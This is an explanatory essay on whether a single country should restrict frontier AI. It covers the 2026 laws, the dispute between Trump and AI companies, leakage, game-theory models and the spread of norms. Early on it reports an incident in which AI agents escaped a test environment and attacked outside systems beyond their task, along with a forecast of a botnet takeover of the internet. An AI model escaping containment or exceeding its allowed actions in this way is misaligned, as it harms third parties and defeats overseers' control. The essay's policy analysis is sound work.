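# The case for and against unilateral national restrictions on frontier AI

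## What a national restriction on frontier AI is, and what it means to act alone

A unilateral restriction on frontier AI is a binding rule that one country, or a bloc such as the European Union, places on the most capable AI systems without waiting for others to do the same. Supporters believe such rules can lower the risk of serious accidents and misuse, and give other governments a model to copy. Opponents answer that companies in many countries can build AI, so a government that restrains its own developers only shifts the work and the advantage to developers elsewhere. Governments have had similar arguments over ozone-depleting chemicals, weapons and carbon emissions. The argument over AI intensified in autumn 2026, when the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development and President Donald Trump refused, citing competition with China.

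### Frontier AI and its developers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Center for American Progress points out in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the term is a moving benchmark, because today's frontier model drops out of the class as better ones appear. A rule that sets a fixed threshold for computing power or test scores will therefore cover a different set of models each year.

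Few companies have the very large computing resources needed to build these models. The Center for American Progress puts three American developers clearly in front: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI also develop frontier models in the United States, and the Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The United States, acting alone, can therefore restrict the leading developers at home. The European Union's own developers are smaller, so when it acts alone it mostly reaches the leading companies as foreign sellers that want European customers.

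A catastrophic AI failure would spread beyond the country where it began. People can misuse a model far from where it was built. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, describes an Anthropic report on users in unnamed countries who tried to get Claude's help with research that could aid in building bioweapons. Malfunctions could also spread. In summer 2026, a large group of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment at an American company and attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. The economic damage was minimal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a more capable group with similar faults could, within six to twelve months, take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars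 of damage.

This is one person's forecast, and Dario Amodei, who made it, runs Anthropic, a competitor of the company concerned. But the route he describes does not depend on his timetable, because hostile software spreads through networks regardless of its maker's nationality. A country's own law therefore cannot protect it from a failure abroad, and part of the benefit of its restraint goes to foreigners who bear none of the burden.

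### The possible rules, from light to heavy

"Restriction" covers measures of very different weight. In rising order:

1. Disclosure duty: developers publish or report their safety plans, test results or incidents.
2. Outside testing: independent evaluators or a public body examine the models and the company's safeguards.
3. Power to block a release: an authority can keep a model off the market until its maker meets certain conditions.
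4. Limits on the speed of progress: developers may improve their models only at a set rate, or only as safety work catches up.
5. Moratorium: developers stop building models above some level for a period.

Capability limits are rules that forbid, delay or slow the building or release of models above some level of ability or computing power. They include blocking powers, speed limits and moratoriums. A disclosure duty lets a company build what it likes as long as it reports on it. People in the debate often confuse speed limits with moratoriums. Amodei wants what he calls pacing, which he distinguishes from any halt to training. Companies would take the time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

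The heavier measures also depend on the lighter ones. An authority can hardly decide which model to block without tests it trusts. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment by the Institute for Security and Technology, makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework. It argues that the blueprint presents severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits as a list of obligations, when they are a sequence with prerequisites that the blueprint doesn't state.

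### Acting alone, with allies or by global agreement

A government acts alone when its rule binds developers regardless of what other governments do. It acts with allies when a group of friendly countries adopts common rules without their rivals. A global agreement includes the rivals, which for frontier AI means at least the United States and China, and it needs a way for members to verify each other's compliance. Amodei's plan has similar stages, from a commitment by his own company to coordination among democracies and then a global arrangement. A law that takes effect only after other countries pass matching laws is not unilateral in this sense, even if a single parliament wrote it.

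Companies face the same difficulty among themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations expert likens the position of Anthropic and OpenAI to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would do better if both held back, but neither dares to go first. A national law can solve that problem between two American companies by binding both at once, but it doesn't bind a company in Beijing. John Strand, the owner of an American security firm, concluded in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* that restrictions by individual companies or countries will be very hard to sustain until China, the United States and the main developers negotiate together.

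Strand gives an opinion but no measurement. The relevant measure comes from climate economics. Leakage is the increase in the restricted activity abroad that the restriction causes, and the leakage rate is that increase divided by the decrease at home. Suppose a rule cuts domestic training of frontier models by 100 units of computing, and foreign companies do 30 more units as a result. The leakage rate is 30 percent, and the world total falls by 70 units.

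At a rate of 100 percent, the rule moves training abroad without reducing the world total. Above 100 percent, it increases the total. If training falls by 100 units at home and rises by 120 abroad, the world total rises by 20. The rate can also be negative. Foreign developers who learn by copying the leaders have less to copy when the leaders slow down. If they train 10 units less as a result, and training at home falls by 100, the world total falls by 110.

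Leakage includes only the growth in training abroad that happens because of the rule. If training abroad grows by 80 units in the year after the rule, and 50 of those would have come anyway, leakage is 30 units. Nobody can observe the 50 directly, so any estimate of leakage rests on a judgement about what would have happened without the rule.

The leakage rate counts units of training, which may be more dangerous abroad than at home. Assume, crudely, that risk rises in proportion to training. With leakage of 30 percent, the rule still lowers total risk as long as a unit of training abroad is less than about 3.3 times as dangerous as a unit at home (100 divided by 30). If foreign developers are careless enough to exceed that ratio, the rule raises total risk even though it reduces total training. The rate may be meaningless for a disclosure duty, because the duty need not reduce training at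 home. The concern there is whether companies leave to escape the duty.

### The rules in force in December 2026

Several governments have already acted without waiting for the rest.

| Place | Law | Status in December 2026 | Main demand on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; the European Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents; the Commission can order a model off the market |
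| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents |
| New York | RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026, with at least a year's grace before fines | Assess and manage the risks of the largest models |
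| China | Interim Measures on generative AI services | In force since August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register before offering many services to the public |

Most of these requirements concern disclosure and risk management. The European Union and China can keep a model from the public, though China's assessment deals largely with the content a service produces. None of the five laws limits the speed of progress or imposes a moratorium. No government in the table has tried either measure, so evidence about their effects has to come from other industries or from reasoning.

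The United States has no comparable federal law. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported agreements under which Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let the government test their models. In June, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. Its aims include early government access to the models, according to a law firm's summary, Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). In August, the administration completed a voluntary framework for evaluating new models but declined to publish it. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the framework reportedly includes a 30-day review during which even the developer's own staff would have limited access to the model.

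Calling the US approach "voluntary" needs some qualification. The June order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models, but ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which removed them from public access. When OpenAI previewed its next model that month, it limited the launch to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, calls the result a de facto licensing system. That label is open to dispute, but the withdrawal is not in doubt. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) also describes it, and adds that officials worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned. The US government has thus blocked a release on its own authority, without a standing rule that developers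 could use to predict when it will do so again.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because the summer's incident had shown how a group of agents could go wrong. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. Within a day, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him. But the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead at full speed, as The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

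Trump answered on 13 September, during a visit to Ireland. He said some guardrails were possible but named none, and said "negative forces" were raising fears of things that would not happen. His main reason was that he wanted to keep the American lead over China, because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks. The Chinese government dismissed the companies' appeal as fearmongering.

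On the same day, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that Congress should resist imposing an "emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Two days later he told reporters more bluntly that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and that companies that wanted to slow down could do so themselves. He also rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI. Yet in the same conversation, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he said that the country needed independent auditors and transparency from developers. Johnson was thus refusing something that Amodei had not requested, and favouring two of the lighter measures that Amodei's plan depends on. They disagreed about whether anyone should limit the pace of AI development,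 and whether government should compel it.

The administration's answer came on 29 September, when Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred name for AI). The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Under the accord, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

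1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended hacking.
2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

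The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and none of its four layers slows development or gives the government the power to block a model, though its text leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed but described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Leaders who wanted a slowdown and leaders who wanted full speed could both sign because the accord did not settle the pace of development.

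By 2 October the president had also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, even after progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). People who argue against acting alone often recommend a joint agreement instead, but the government of the leading country had turned down both options.

On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported his suggestion that countries might start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he told the Security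 Council the next day that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. Guterres can bring states together and urge them to act, but he cannot bind them, and allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) noted that he leaves office at the end of December.

A week later, on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He quoted a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that studies advanced models. The institute's experts saw evidence that companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models, but were highly uncertain how far this would go. The transcript is in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

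### Where the sides part

Hardly anyone defends having no safeguards, and most people in this debate would prefer that every country adopted them together. The dispute is about what one government should do when the others have not agreed to act. Much of the disagreement is about facts. If a country restrains its developers, how much of their work moves abroad, and does a duty to publish safety plans have the same effect as a cap on capability? Do other governments copy the rule, ignore it or exploit it? How many months of its lead can a country give up before a rival gains something that matters, and does the rival speed up or slow down when the leader slows? Can a government protect its rule by setting conditions on foreign models that enter its market? Even if all these facts were known, people could still disagree about whether expecting others to build a dangerous system anyway excuses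 a country or company for building it first.

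## The case against: a country that restrains itself alone loses ground without making anyone safer

The argument against acting alone has four premises. An AI catastrophe could start anywhere, so the risk is global. Rival countries will not stop building. The restricted work therefore moves abroad, or foreign developers overtake domestic ones. The country that held back loses its influence over how the world builds AI. If all four hold, that country bears the whole burden of its restraint without making anyone safer.

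### Two groups of opponents

Some people who make this argument, including Trump and Johnson, think the American lead matters more than the risk of moving fast. In a television interview on 13 September, Johnson warned that "China will overlap us" if the government starts to regulate AI development, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was milder. He wanted AI companies to answer for what they create but thought it important to stay ahead of China, according to a Reuters report that Qi (2026) paraphrases in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

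Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, gives the fullest version of this argument in *Regulating AI Development* (2026). He treats American leadership as a policy goal in itself. He argues that if capable AI is coming whatever any one country does, it matters a great deal who develops it first, and he prefers American and allied companies that do safety research and owe the public some transparency.

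Other opponents want to prohibit the most dangerous AI, and object to unilateral restrictions because they would not achieve this. The campaign group ControlAI rejects both deregulation and a ban on new American data centers. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, call such a ban unilateral disarmament. They want an international prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that could outcompete humanity as a whole. The prohibition would take effect only once enough countries had joined, and members would verify one another's compliance and punish violators with sanctions or export controls. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the size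 of training runs and monitors AI chips.

Koonin and ControlAI both support some national rules. Koonin would make companies in the United States keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and let a government body see them in confidence. Leahy and Alfour think it is good for a country to ban superintelligence on its own, because a system that nobody can control threatens the government of the country that builds it as well as everyone else. They object to a country giving up data centers and today's models on its own, since these also serve the army, science and the economy. So both would accept a disclosure duty or a narrow ban that protects the country adopting it, but they oppose a country slowing its general progress in AI while others continue.

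### The four premises

Koonin makes the broadest version of the argument that AI development is global. He argues that no single jurisdiction can determine what capabilities exist, because dozens of countries and hundreds of institutions develop AI, the methods are public and computing power is for sale. But his example of a training run that outsiders could not detect involves a 70-billion-parameter model trained on rented machines, which is far from the frontier. The best reply is that a government can reduce a global risk if the leading developers are in its country, even if it cannot eliminate that risk.

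Koonin doubts that rivals would stop, citing the record of international agreements. He argues that states comply only when they give up little by doing so, and that AI offers military as well as economic advantages. Outsiders could see whether a democracy was keeping its promises, but could hardly check a closed state, because training a model leaves no seismic or atmospheric trace. Leahy and Alfour likewise call a unilateral ban a "leap of faith".

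Chinese reactions to the September appeal give this premise some support. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, told Qi that no company will really slow down and that each wants the others to do so while it keeps going. A state newspaper chooses which experts to quote, so this is weak evidence of what Chinese developers would do, but it suggests that Beijing may see American restraint as a trick to protect a lead. Still, rivals that refuse to stop could slow down when the leader does, if much of their progress comes from copying it. Leahy and Alfour themselves write that China has used public access to American systems to make its own versions, which are nearly as strong.

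Under the third premise, companies may leave or others may pass them. Koonin contrasts AI companies with banks. A bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, which gives its supervisors power over it. An AI company that found supervision intolerable "could relocate, distribute, or open-source" its work. Leahy and Alfour add that American companies could build their data centers in the United Arab Emirates or get more from the ones they have. They cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI employee, that the early language model GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 to train and that an equivalent model now costs about $73. A ban on new data centers would not prevent such efficiency gains.

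That is a good objection to banning buildings, but it would apply just as well if every country banned them together. A government can apply its rule to any company that sells in the home market, so a developer that moves abroad must still comply or lose those customers. A later section examines the evidence on whether developers would move.

The premise about influence matters most to people whose priority is keeping the lead. Koonin calls regulation that slows the West alone "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". He argues that people who worry about bias and accountability should want frontier development to stay where courts, campaigners and voters can influence it. Amodei agrees in part, though he wants a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects stopping or pausing AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states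 to build AI first".

A country can also gain influence by supplying open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and build on. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that developing countries are coming to depend on Chinese technology. Users downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, three billion times in six months. He argues that requiring companies to test models before release, and to be able to withdraw them afterwards, would keep American companies out of this market.

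In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He says those who fear it seldom specify which capabilities would matter, how large the lead would have to be, or how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances.

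### When one careless developer is enough

Economists have a model for risks of this kind. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), Jack Hirshleifer imagined a round island where each resident builds the sea wall along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so the lowest wall determines how safe everyone is. Scott Barrett applied the idea to international cooperation in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Smallpox is an example, because as long as it survived in one country, every other country had to keep guarding against it.

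If a single developer can cause a catastrophe, AI safety depends heavily on the least careful one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five careful developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a sixth, careless developer has a 20 percent chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 24 percent. A national rule that halves the risk at all five careful developers lowers this only to 22 percent. If the rule also drives one of the five to a country where it becomes as careless as the sixth, the chance rises to 37 percent. Bringing the careless developer up to the standard of the others would lower the chance from 24 to 6 percent, which is why people who take this view put their effort into a worldwide agreement.

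The calculation assumes that the careless developer can already build something catastrophic. If only the leading developers can, the risk depends on their conduct for as long as their lead lasts, and a rule that binds them covers most of it. Once others catch up, the risk again depends on the least careful developer.

Hirshleifer also described the opposite case, in which the best single effort protects everyone, as when one laboratory finds a vaccine. Amodei argues that well-built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. To the extent that he is right, slowing the most careful developers delays the tools on which everyone's defence depends, a harm that the weakest-link model omits.

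### A game between two countries

In *Global Environmental Problems* (1991), the economist Michael Hoel asked what happens when one country cuts its pollution and others are free to respond. His reasoning also fits a shared risk from AI. Suppose countries A and B each choose a speed of AI development, *x*, and let *T* be the total of the two speeds. Each country's payoff is

10*x* − *x*²/2 − *T*²/4

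The first term is the benefit of developing AI. The second is the country's own cost, which rises more and more steeply as the country develops AI faster. The third is the risk, which both countries bear in full whoever creates it.

Each country speeds up until it would lose as much as it gains by going slightly faster, which happens when 10 − *x* = *T*/2. If the other country's speed is *y*, the best choice is therefore *x* = (20 − *y*)/3. When both choose this way, each picks 5. If A binds itself to a speed of 2, B's best choice rises to (20 − 2)/3, or 6.

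| Situation | A's speed | B's speed | Total | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each chooses alone | 5 | 5 | 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| A commits to 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 26 |
| Both agree on the best common speed | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

A has cut its speed by 3 and B has raised its own by 1, so the leakage rate is 33 percent. A's payoff falls from 12.5 to 2, while B's more than doubles. A gives up 19.5 in net benefits from AI to avoid 9 in risk. B also avoids 9 in risk and gains 4.5 from going faster.

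The game thus supports half of the case against acting alone. The restrained country loses a lot of ground, but the total still falls from 10 to 8, and the harm from risk falls from 25 to 16 for each country. Their combined payoff rises from 25 to 28, but B gains more than the entire increase, so A ends up worse off and has little reason to restrain itself.

B speeds up because A's restraint has made extra speed less dangerous. B never speeds up enough to restore the old total, because the danger would then be as high as before and B's own costs would be higher. Leakage in this game therefore stays below 100 percent. The conclusion that restraint makes nobody safer requires an assumption that the game leaves out. A's companies might move to B, B might speed up to win a race, or B might be so careless that each unit of its development is more than three times as dangerous as A's.

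### Restraint before a negotiation

Hoel then asked what happens if the countries negotiate after one has already cut back. A country's bargaining power depends on how well it would do if the talks failed. Before A acts, each country would get 12.5 without a deal. The best agreement gives them a combined 33.3, so splitting the gain equally gives each about 16.7.

Now suppose that A has committed to a speed of 2 even if the talks fail. Without a deal, B gets 26 and A gets only 2, so B will refuse a deal that gives it 16.7. If they can compensate each other and again divide the gain equally, A has to pay B 12 to slow down, which leaves A with 4.7 and B with 28.7. By restraining itself early, A has lost most of what it could have gained from the talks. Hoel also found that when one country has acted unselfishly beforehand, the eventual agreement sometimes leaves more pollution than if both had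 bargained selfishly from the start.

All this depends on the commitment being irreversible. If A can lift its rule when the talks break down, it still has 12.5 to fall back on and loses none of its bargaining power. The game also assumes that B learns nothing from A. In reality, other governments may learn from a country's rule that safety is less of a burden than they feared, and much of the case for acting first rests on that possibility.

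### Anthropic and Britain change their order of work

A company and a government have both moved towards this reasoning. Anthropic's first scaling policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks dating from September 2023, committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer commits to following those recommendations on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* confirms that the old policy had presented some of them as unilateral commitments.

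Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research. The company says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

It kept some commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until it matches them. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

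Anthropic (2026) blamed the change partly on competition, but also on an anti-regulatory political climate and the difficulty of measuring whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Some of the security Anthropic had once envisioned for later models was more than any one company could provide. The company also reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, and that it had introduced its own stricter safeguards in 2025 at reasonable cost. Anthropic is judging its own record, but this is evidence against the premise that others never follow.

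Nine months later, Anthropic did hold back alone. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety work. Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January disappoints him, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The delay is consistent with the revised policy, because Anthropic can end it at any time and has not promised to keep waiting if its competitors do not.

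Britain has put off passing its own AI law. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government promised to seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill again in September 2026. But Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

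Burnham's choice fits the case against acting alone, though it does not show that he accepts every premise. Britain hosts much of Google DeepMind's work but few other frontier developers, so a British limit on development would cover only a small part of frontier development worldwide. A disclosure duty would be easier to adopt alone. International principles would not replace the bill, because Britain would still need its own law to make them binding on companies.

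## The case for: one country's rules lower risk and make it likelier that others follow

A national limit on AI development would reach most frontier developers if the United States adopted it, but few if Britain did. The case for acting alone is that a rule in the country where most leading developers work lowers the risk even if no other government acts. The rule may also lead other governments to do more, because they learn from it, copy it, or stop fearing that the leader will race ahead if they hold back.

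### The direct effect

Supporters of acting alone assume that the leading developers create most of the danger, whereas the earlier calculation assumed that one careless developer did. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three leading American developers each have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and three weaker foreign developers each have a 1 percent chance. The chance of a catastrophe that year is then about 17 percent. An American rule that halves each American developer's risk lowers this to 10 percent. The rule would have to raise each foreign developer's risk from 1 percent to about 3.5 percent to cancel this gain.

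This works only while American developers are clearly ahead, because an American rule covers less of the danger as others catch up. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) place the best Chinese models at or near the frontier. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026, though popularity is a poor measure of capability because these models are also cheap.

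### Katja Grace's reply to the arms-race objection

In 2022, few people who feared that AI could cause human extinction seriously considered slowing it down. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that they were dismissing the idea too quickly. She pointed out that people often hold back valuable technologies for safety or ethical reasons. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning, for example, though countries never explicitly coordinated on this. When someone in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities imprisoned him.

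She argued mainly against the claim that a country that slows down loses an arms race. She compared three games in which two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds gives up 1 unit. In the arms race, a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. In the "suicide race", if either player builds, everything is destroyed and each player loses 10. In the "safety-or-suicide race", building destroys everything half the time, and otherwise the outcome is the same as in the arms race.

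| Your average payoff | Neither builds | Only you build | Only your rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Safety-or-suicide race | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

Whatever your rival does, you do best by building in the arms race and by not building in the suicide race. In the safety-or-suicide race, you do best by matching your rival. With these payoffs, matching is best when the chance of destruction is between 45 and 90 percent. If destruction meant a loss of 100 units instead of 10, which is closer to how most people see extinction, matching would be best from about 8 percent upwards.

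In Hoel's game, B speeds up when A slows down, but in a matching game, a rival who sees that the other side has bound itself to stop does best by stopping too. This works only if the rival believes in the danger. A government that puts the chance of destruction near zero still sees an arms race and builds, and the country that held back loses 10 units, the worst result in that game. Grace accepts this and would combine restraint with talks, rather than hold back and hope that a mistaken rival recognizes the danger. She also stresses that she made up the numbers and is arguing only that nobody should assume an arms race.

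In another of her models, a country can gain from caution even when its rival is racing. The country puts everything into safety and gives up any chance of finishing first. The rival does no safety work of its own but gets half the benefit of the country's. With the values she chose, this is still the country's best strategy, because a fairly safe victory for the rival is better than an unsafe victory at home. The result depends on the rival using the safety research.

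Grace also argued that countries can coordinate without a treaty by adopting similar local rules, because every government has reason to fear losing power to systems it cannot control. She thought even a couple of years' delay could help, since researchers would make progress on safety and politics might change.

Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown. By September 2026 several of them were publicly asking for one, but the results so far are an accord that doesn't limit the pace of development and a delay of some weeks at Anthropic. Persuading executives seems to achieve little unless a rule also binds their competitors. Grace also suggested that if only fear of China kept the United States from acting, China could propose a mutual slowdown and the United States would agree. In 2026 China dismissed the companies' appeal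 for a slowdown, and Trump rejected calls to work with China on safety.

### Are domestic rules a form of disarmament?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that American rules would not amount to unilateral disarmament, because China has rules too. China has regulated recommendation algorithms since 2021, synthetic media since 2022 and generative AI since 2023. By the end of 2025, developers had registered more than 700 large models with the authorities. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry. They add that Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips, which were better than the Chinese alternatives, and that a country that put the AI race above everything else would have bought them.

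The registrations are good evidence against the claim that any rule gives China the lead. They are weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because the Chinese reviews mostly cover content. The decision on chips could also be part of a longer race, in which China accepts slower models now to build its own chip industry.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, question whether AI competition is a race, since it has no finish line like the Moon landing and followers soon copy each advance. They think an American lead is worth having, as in any other industry. But governments weigh such leads against safety when they regulate medicines, chemicals and cars, and Arbel and Tokson see no reason to exempt AI. They doubt that self-improving AI would give one country a lasting advantage, because chips and electricity would still limit it. If they are wrong about that, a few months' lead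 could matter far more than in other industries.

### Leading by example

Other governments may follow because they can learn something from a decision that requires a sacrifice. Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, asked how a leader with reasons to mislead people can still get them to follow voluntarily. Weber (2015), in *The Economics of Effective Leadership*, explains the answer with a boss and a worker who each decide whether to work at the weekend. The work is equally likely to have high, moderate or low value, and only the boss knows which. If both stay at home, each gets 100.

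When the value is low, the boss gets 0 from working, even if the worker comes in too, and so has no reason to bluff. A worker who sees the boss at work can therefore infer that the value is high or moderate. Joining in gives the worker 300 if the value is high and 150 if it is moderate, an average of 225. Staying at home gives 250 or 175, an average of 212.5, so the worker joins. A worker who knew that the value was moderate would stay at home, because 175 is more than 150.

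Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund tested this with real money. Weber reports that followers who did not know the value copied a leader who worked 81 percent of the time, while those who knew it did so only a third of the time.

For the same thing to happen with AI, the first country must know more about the danger than the others do. The United States probably does, because its companies see their strongest models before anyone else. The rule must also require too great a sacrifice to be a bluff. A disclosure duty requires little sacrifice, so foreign governments can infer little from it. A capability limit would be more convincing, though a rival may discount even that if it thinks the leader would lose little by waiting. And followers must gain by joining if the danger is real. If they already understand the danger and would rather let the leader bear the burden, the example will have much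 less influence on them.

Experimenters disagree about why people follow a leader's example. *Leadership in Teams*, a test of Hermalin's model, found that leading by example worked more through reciprocity than through information. That would make the United States and China less likely to follow each other's AI restrictions, since they have little goodwill to reciprocate.

*Leadership and International Climate Cooperation* (Schwerhoff, 2013) applies these ideas to countries and adds that a leader can make it cheaper for others to follow. They can copy rules that worked, use the technology that companies developed to comply, and see what compliance costs, which governments usually overestimate beforehand. In one experiment framed around climate change, groups with a leader invested 13 percent more, but the leaders did not recover all they had spent. *Leadership and Climate Policy* (2021)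 reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, a leader that must act to reveal the cost makes the world worse off unless others cut their own efforts only slightly in response.

The two-country game roughly shows how likely imitation must be for a country to gain by going first. Each country got 12.5 when each chose its speed independently. Suppose A now commits to a lower speed, and B either copies it or picks the speed that suits B best.

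| A's speed | A's payoff if B does not copy | A's payoff if B copies | Chance of copying at which A breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.2 | 16 | 39% |
| 3.3 | 8.0 | 16.7 | 52% |
| 2 | 2 | 14 | 88% |

A mild restriction is worthwhile for A even if B probably won't copy it, but a severe one makes sense only if A is almost sure that B will copy it, or if A also values the benefit to B.

### How norms spread

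Governments also imitate one another to gain approval. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes three stages in the spread of an international norm, a shared standard of proper behaviour. Campaigners first persuade a few governments. Once a critical mass has adopted the norm, rarely less than a third of all states, others join quickly, even without pressure at home, because their leaders want to belong and to look legitimate. Eventually people take the norm for granted. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, and about 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years.

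AI rules have not spread that far. Only 29 states have the binding rules described earlier (the EU's 27 members, South Korea and China), and a third of the UN's members would be about 64. Even 64 would not be enough without the critical states, which Finnemore and Sikkink define as those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. For a capability limit, both the United States and China are critical, because a hundred states without frontier developers could all ban superintelligence and barely change the risk. The landmine ban spread although the United States refused to join, and the political scientist Margarita Petrova argues that new norms can even take off because great powers oppose them. But unlike a capability limit, giving up landmines makes a state's own fields safer whatever other states do.

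Norms also spread more easily when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and the cause is obvious. Campaigners against landmines could show photographs of the wounded, whereas people who warn of an AI catastrophe still rely mostly on forecasts.

### Company safety policies, 2023 to 2026

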